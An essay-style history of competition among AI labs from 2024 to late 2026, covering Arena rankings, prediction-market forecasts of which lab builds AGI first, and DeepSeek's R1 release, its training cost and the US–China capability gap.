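Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, in three sizes, the largest of which was Opus. Much of the evidence that it had caught up with OpenAI came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of such votes into scores, on a scale borrowed from chess:

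P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

P is the probability that voters prefer model A's answer to model B's, and R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes. A lead of 10 points means about 51%, so a model can rank first by a margin that no individual user would notice.

According to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024), Claude 3 Opus had become the first model to take first place in the Arena from GPT-4 by 27 March 2024, but an updated GPT-4 had retaken it by 12 April. Opus stayed ahead on long requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) observed that the best available models came from a company other than OpenAI "for the first time", and that everyone else had taken a year to catch up with GPT-4.

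Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 20 June. It cost a fifth as much to use as Opus and ran twice as fast. Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, thought it was probably the best language model available, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recommended it to almost everyone who wanted a model to talk to. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic and Google's new mid-sized models are on par with GPT-4o*, saw large price cuts from the leading labs but only small gains in performance. On Arena, the model ranked second overall, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, but first for coding.

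Epoch AI, a research group, has since combined many tests into a single index. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points, against 128 for GPT-4o, and ranks it first of the 60 models the group tracked at the time of release (Epoch AI, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). The scores support Willison on the order and Lee on the size of the gap. By mid-2024 OpenAI no longer had a clear lead in released models, although ChatGPT remained far more famous than Claude.

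### Anthropic's standing in coding and business

Anthropic sold mostly to other businesses, which built its models into their own products. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, though the company was still losing money.

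The most widely quoted estimates of Anthropic's market share came from Menlo Ventures, one of its main investors. In July 2025, Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 32% of businesses' use of language models, compared with 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. For coding, it estimated Anthropic's share at 42%, twice OpenAI's. These estimates deserve less weight than Anthropic's revenue because they came from a survey of about 150 technical managers and Menlo had a financial interest in the result.

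The claim about coding has better support, because some of it comes from a competitor. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind engineer who said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were pulling ahead in coding and in agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The engineer was speaking with hindsight and had a grievance about priorities, but Google also acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and agents.

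### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google's recovery was clearest on the Arena leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro entered in first place when Google released it in March 2025. It was also first at the end of August, September and October, according to the market results in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), even though OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, was first at the end of November, December and January.

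Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, attributed Gemini 3's new standing to strong test results in reasoning, mathematics and code, and to the app's growth to 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Its lead was larger than the 150 million difference between these figures, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month.

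Altman warned his staff in late November to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's resurgence. On 1 December he declared a "code red" in a memo, repeating the term that Google's management had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) then confirmed it through people familiar with the matter, who described a "surge" of work on ChatGPT that would delay other projects. The Information reported that these included advertising and AI agents.

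The memo is good evidence that OpenAI feared losing users, but poor evidence that Altman thought Google would build AGI first. He also told staff that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. He was trying to improve a consumer product, and may even have favoured it over the research by postponing work on agents.

### Forecasts of the best model and of the first AGI

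By this time people were betting on the labs, and the bets left a better numerical record of expectations than exists for the DeepMind years. The largest markets were on which company would have the top model on Arena on a set date. In November 2024 Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, opened a market on which company would lead at the end of 2025. *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 newsletter article by Kubinec, reports that traders then broadly agreed on OpenAI. The odds that a Chinese model would rank first crossed 40% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but were about 2% by late December. The odds for xAI, Musk's AI company, rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of its Grok 3 model, and passed those for both OpenAI and Google. Google's odds rose gradually, then jumped to more than 91% shortly after the release of Gemini 3.

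*Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* was a copy of Kalshi's question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Traders there gave Google a 34% chance and OpenAI 25% on 3 April, and 52% and 19% on 9 July. They had therefore shifted toward Google months before Altman's memo, and they were right. But a price of 91% for an event six weeks away mostly reflects the expectation that the current leader will stay ahead that long.

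Forecasts of which lab would develop AGI first were less settled. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities without staking money, the earliest surviving figures for *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) put Alphabet well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. The question opened on 7 August, and the figures could date from any time between mid-August and mid-November. Traders in a Manifold market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, considered OpenAI the most likely in April and still did in November, though by a smaller margin.

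| Forecast of the first AGI | Participants | Google or Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, saved 4 April 2025 | 51 | 20% | 31% | 16% |
| Metaculus, August to mid-November 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Metaculus, about 20 November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| Manifold, saved 24 November 2025 | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

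Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the questions. Manifold's market required the winner to publicly reveal an AI that could match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs of 2024, up to the median salary for each. If nobody had done so by 2030, whoever had made the most progress would win. Metaculus' question stays open until the end of 2075. Someone who expected AGI to take decades had more reason to favour Google than someone forecasting the leader in 2029, because Google's money and chips would outlast any one generation of models.

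Neither number is very reliable. The Manifold market contained about 3,500 units of play money in April and 4,700 in November, when the site was giving every new user 1,000. One trader who had bet against OpenAI complained of "people bullish on OpenAI for no reason at all". Around December, The Information found two other Manifold markets in which Google DeepMind was the favourite, so traders on the same site disagreed. On Metaculus, Alphabet's share had hardly moved two days after Gemini 3 came out, and the number of forecasters had not changed. The forecasters may have thought one model should not alter a forecast about AGI, or most may not have returned to the page.

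The real-money markets had more participants, but some of their forecasts were odd. Kubinec pointed out that traders on Polymarket, another exchange, gave OpenAI a 29% chance and Anthropic a 36% chance of being acquired within about a year, although hardly any buyer could have afforded either company.

### The verdict on Google in 2026

At the end of 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on Arena in February, and Anthropic led at the end of every month from then until September. On 11 February, *The 4 step approach Google's AI boss used* (Shontell, 2026) still described Hassabis as "the one to beat".

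Traders' opinions changed quickly. On 24 March they gave Anthropic a 97% chance of leading at the end of that month, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). For December, they gave Anthropic a 48% chance, Google 26% and OpenAI 14%. Forecasts of which company would build the first AGI changed much less. By June Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on Metaculus, but Alphabet was still first, only about two points lower than in November. The question had 98 forecasters by July.

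That summer was hard for Google. In May it had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June, but the model was still unreleased at the start of August. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. In August Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the researchers behind the Atari paper, and Jeff Dean left the company. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's neglect of coding. If they were right, the cause already existed in 2025, when Gemini was leading a leaderboard where people vote on answers to their own requests. Hill-Smith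 added that Google could still do very well overall because it owned its chips, its cloud business and products with billions of users.

Google then recovered again. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of test results in October 2026, and that month's Polymarket contract resolved in Google's favor. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But on 24 November, three Gemini 4 models led Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523.

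Google's recovery is evidence against the forecast in Anthropic's 2023 pitch, because Google had fallen well behind in the summer of 2026 and was level with the leaders by the autumn. But Google had resources that few others could match, and only Google and Anthropic finished any month in first place on Arena between August 2025 and October 2026. The forecast may therefore still prove right about smaller labs.

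## DeepSeek's January 2025 release and the American lead

Until 2025, people asking who would build AGI first mostly compared American labs with one another and with Google's DeepMind. China hardly appears in the emails of OpenAI's founders. On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article headlined "Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030" and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). He assumed that American labs would make the advances and that China would take them. He also called Beijing's plan "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path for OpenAI to become a business and eventually a government project. They were already discussing a change of structure, so their fear of China also gave them a convenient argument for it.

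By 2024 a common estimate was that Chinese labs were about two years behind American ones. Joseph Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave that estimate in April, and in May Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. Tsai had little reason to belittle his own company's models, though he also blamed American limits on chip exports, which had hurt Alibaba's cloud business.

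These estimates were going out of date as people made them. According to *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, the leading American models were ahead of the Chinese ones at the end of 2023 by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 24.3 on MATH and 31.6 on HumanEval (programming). A year later the gaps were 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 points. Some of the narrowing came from the tests, since leading models cannot pull far ahead once they get most questions right. On MMMU, a harder test that includes images, the gap shrank only from 13.5 points to 8.1. Most of the narrowing happened before many people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek.

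### V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a lab in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, both with open weights, so anyone could download and run them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

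To build R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the base version of V3 and used reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had for its Atari program. Simple rules supplied the reward. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

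A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A determines how strongly training makes answers like it more or less likely. Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. An older method needed a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group made that network unnecessary.

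The researchers trained an early version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning. During training, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, but they were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team therefore trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and later on about 800,000 selected answers.

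| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

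DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because its researchers had difficulty accessing o1 in mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close on most programming tests, but it answered fewer factual questions correctly.

Musk's 2017 assumption was at most partly right about R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such material in the last phase of pre-training. Copying could have given V3 a better start, but it does not easily explain R1-Zero's improvement, because the reward depended on correct answers, and OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its full reasoning. DeepSeek then gave its own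 model away to American companies, which was the opposite of what Musk had feared.

### The $5.6 million figure

The number that made DeepSeek famous comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main run, 0.119 million to let the model handle longer texts and 0.005 million for final adjustments. DeepSeek's researchers assumed that an hour on one of their Nvidia H800 chips would cost $2 to rent:

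2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

This figure is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek wrote that it excluded earlier research and experiments with designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips in the cluster. Including the later training of R1 adds little to the total. The revised R1 paper put that extra training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate.

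Many people mistakenly compared the $5.6 million with American labs' total spending, which ran to billions of dollars. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of what it omitted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but DeepSeek had disclosed the omissions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a better comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from 29 January, where he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek had spent about a fifth as much on a somewhat weaker model. Amodei also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of them.

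### The reaction

Markets reacted to the cost figure only after it had been public for a month. By then people could try R1 themselves, and DeepSeek's app had risen to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors evidently feared that labs would need fewer chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling", because in his experience labs that found a cheaper way to train spent the savings on a better model. The following October Nvidia became the first company to be worth $5 trillion. Demand for chips had certainly not collapsed, though that does not prove Amodei right about DeepSeek.

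On 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The comparison implied that a rival had got ahead, but R1's scores did not show this. Andreessen's firm invested in AI companies and he opposed strict regulation of them, so a foreign threat supported his case. President Trump, who had returned to office a week earlier, called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" on 27 January, but also said that cheaper methods were a good thing.

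The heads of rival labs were complimentary and reassuring. On 27 January Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised much better ones. He had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, six days earlier and needed investors to keep believing in expensive computing. On 31 January he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would produce better models but would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", a more informative remark because it went against his interest. On 9 February Hassabis described DeepSeek's model as probably "the best work I've seen come out of China", though he saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it. He too had his own lab's reputation to protect, but his criticism was fair to the extent that OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked.

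### Amodei's argument that DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei had a business to defend, and he had argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China a few weeks before R1 came out. A Chinese lab's success with limited chips was an obvious objection to that policy. Even so, his essay is the most careful of the early responses, because he gave numbers that others could check.

Amodei thought V3 deserved more attention than R1, and described it as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He was counting from when the labs had trained the models, and V3 was released only six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But he also said Sonnet was still notably better on many tests, so DeepSeek would have needed longer to match it fully.

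He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less than Sonnet did. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another factor of two in cost. On this trend, V3 should have cost six to eight times less than Sonnet, which he rounded to eight. V3 cost $5.6 million, so DeepSeek was exactly on the trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, and behind it if Sonnet had cost less.

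The conclusion depends heavily on the guess about how fast costs were falling. If they were only halving every year, the same calculation would lead us to expect V3 to cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than $22 million. Amodei did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had. His conclusion that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" is plausible but unproven. He did concede that it was new and important for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

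Amodei attributed R1 to a temporary "crossover point". Labs had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for the moment any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, when export controls would limit what Chinese labs could do.

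The opposing view was that a lead of a few months had become too short to matter. Altman had admitted that OpenAI's lead would shrink, and a similar argument about open models had appeared in the 2023 "no moat" memo at Google. If a free model soon matches whatever the leader sells, the leader has little time to profit from being first. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) supported this view, calling the performance gap between the United States and China "effectively closed". Amodei thought a short lead could still be decisive, because AI systems can help build better ones, and a country slightly ahead when that begins might pull away. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research will speed up enough for a lead of a few months to matter.

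### Had DeepSeek taken the lead?

In the excitement of January 2025, people often conflated the claims that DeepSeek led, that China had nearly caught up, and that no lab could stay ahead for long. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

With R1, DeepSeek had a good claim to the best open-weight model, but not to the best model overall. It came closest to the overall lead in users' votes. On 24 January, R1 shared first place on Arena with o1 and an experimental Gemini model, after the site adjusted for answer style. Stanford HAI also found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February. But OpenAI had announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 came out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long each open model took to match a publicly available closed model's score on a common index. R1 was 130 days behind on the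 day of its release, counting from the launch of o1-preview.

By September 2025 DeepSeek had fallen further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, so DeepSeek was no longer clearly the cheapest to use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". His department had run the tests to support the president's AI plan. Some of the tests were private, which makes them harder to check but also harder for a lab to train for. The evaluation covered only one Chinese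 company, and by November NIST reported that another, Moonshot, had the most capable Chinese model.

### How far behind was China?

Arena scores support the claim that China had nearly caught up. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 103 points in January 2024 and 23 in February 2025, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. With a 23-point lead, voters would prefer the American model only about 53% of the time. Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. That would be about 40 points if measured against that month's top Arena score of 1,503, so the gap had probably widened since R1's release, although Stanford HAI's report described it as closed.

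Estimates of the lead in months vary much more. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a single index from Artificial Analysis.

*How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of R1. Its results depended on whether outsiders could see the test questions.

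| Source | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | DeepSeek V3 | 7–10 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 |
| Raschka | DeepSeek R1, at release | 4.3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in 2026, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models in 2026, private tests | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 |
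| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2.1 |

The two figures for V4 Pro differ almost fourfold. Labs can tune their models to well-known public tests, and the longer estimates on private tests suggest that open models benefit more from this. The shorter estimates may therefore understate how far behind Chinese labs are. But even the longest estimates are well under the two or three years that Schmidt estimated in 2024.

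The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, but 93 days behind by 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind, so China was about three months ahead among models that anyone could download.

### Could any lab stay ahead?

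The claim that no lab could keep a lead for long holds up best for individual companies. Stanford HAI found that the difference between the top two models on Arena fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking one another. But American labs as a group stayed ahead on most measures. A follower that needs four months to match each model will stay in what Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls "a state of perpetual catch-up" if the leader releases a better one in the meantime.

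Amodei's forecast that the crossover would end quickly has had mixed results. The gap widened after R1, as he expected, but Moonshot and other Chinese labs kept producing competitive reasoning models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the best closed models in late 2026 than R1 had been. Amodei's larger prediction was that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Comparisons of released models are a poor test of that prediction because, as Raschka cautions, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.
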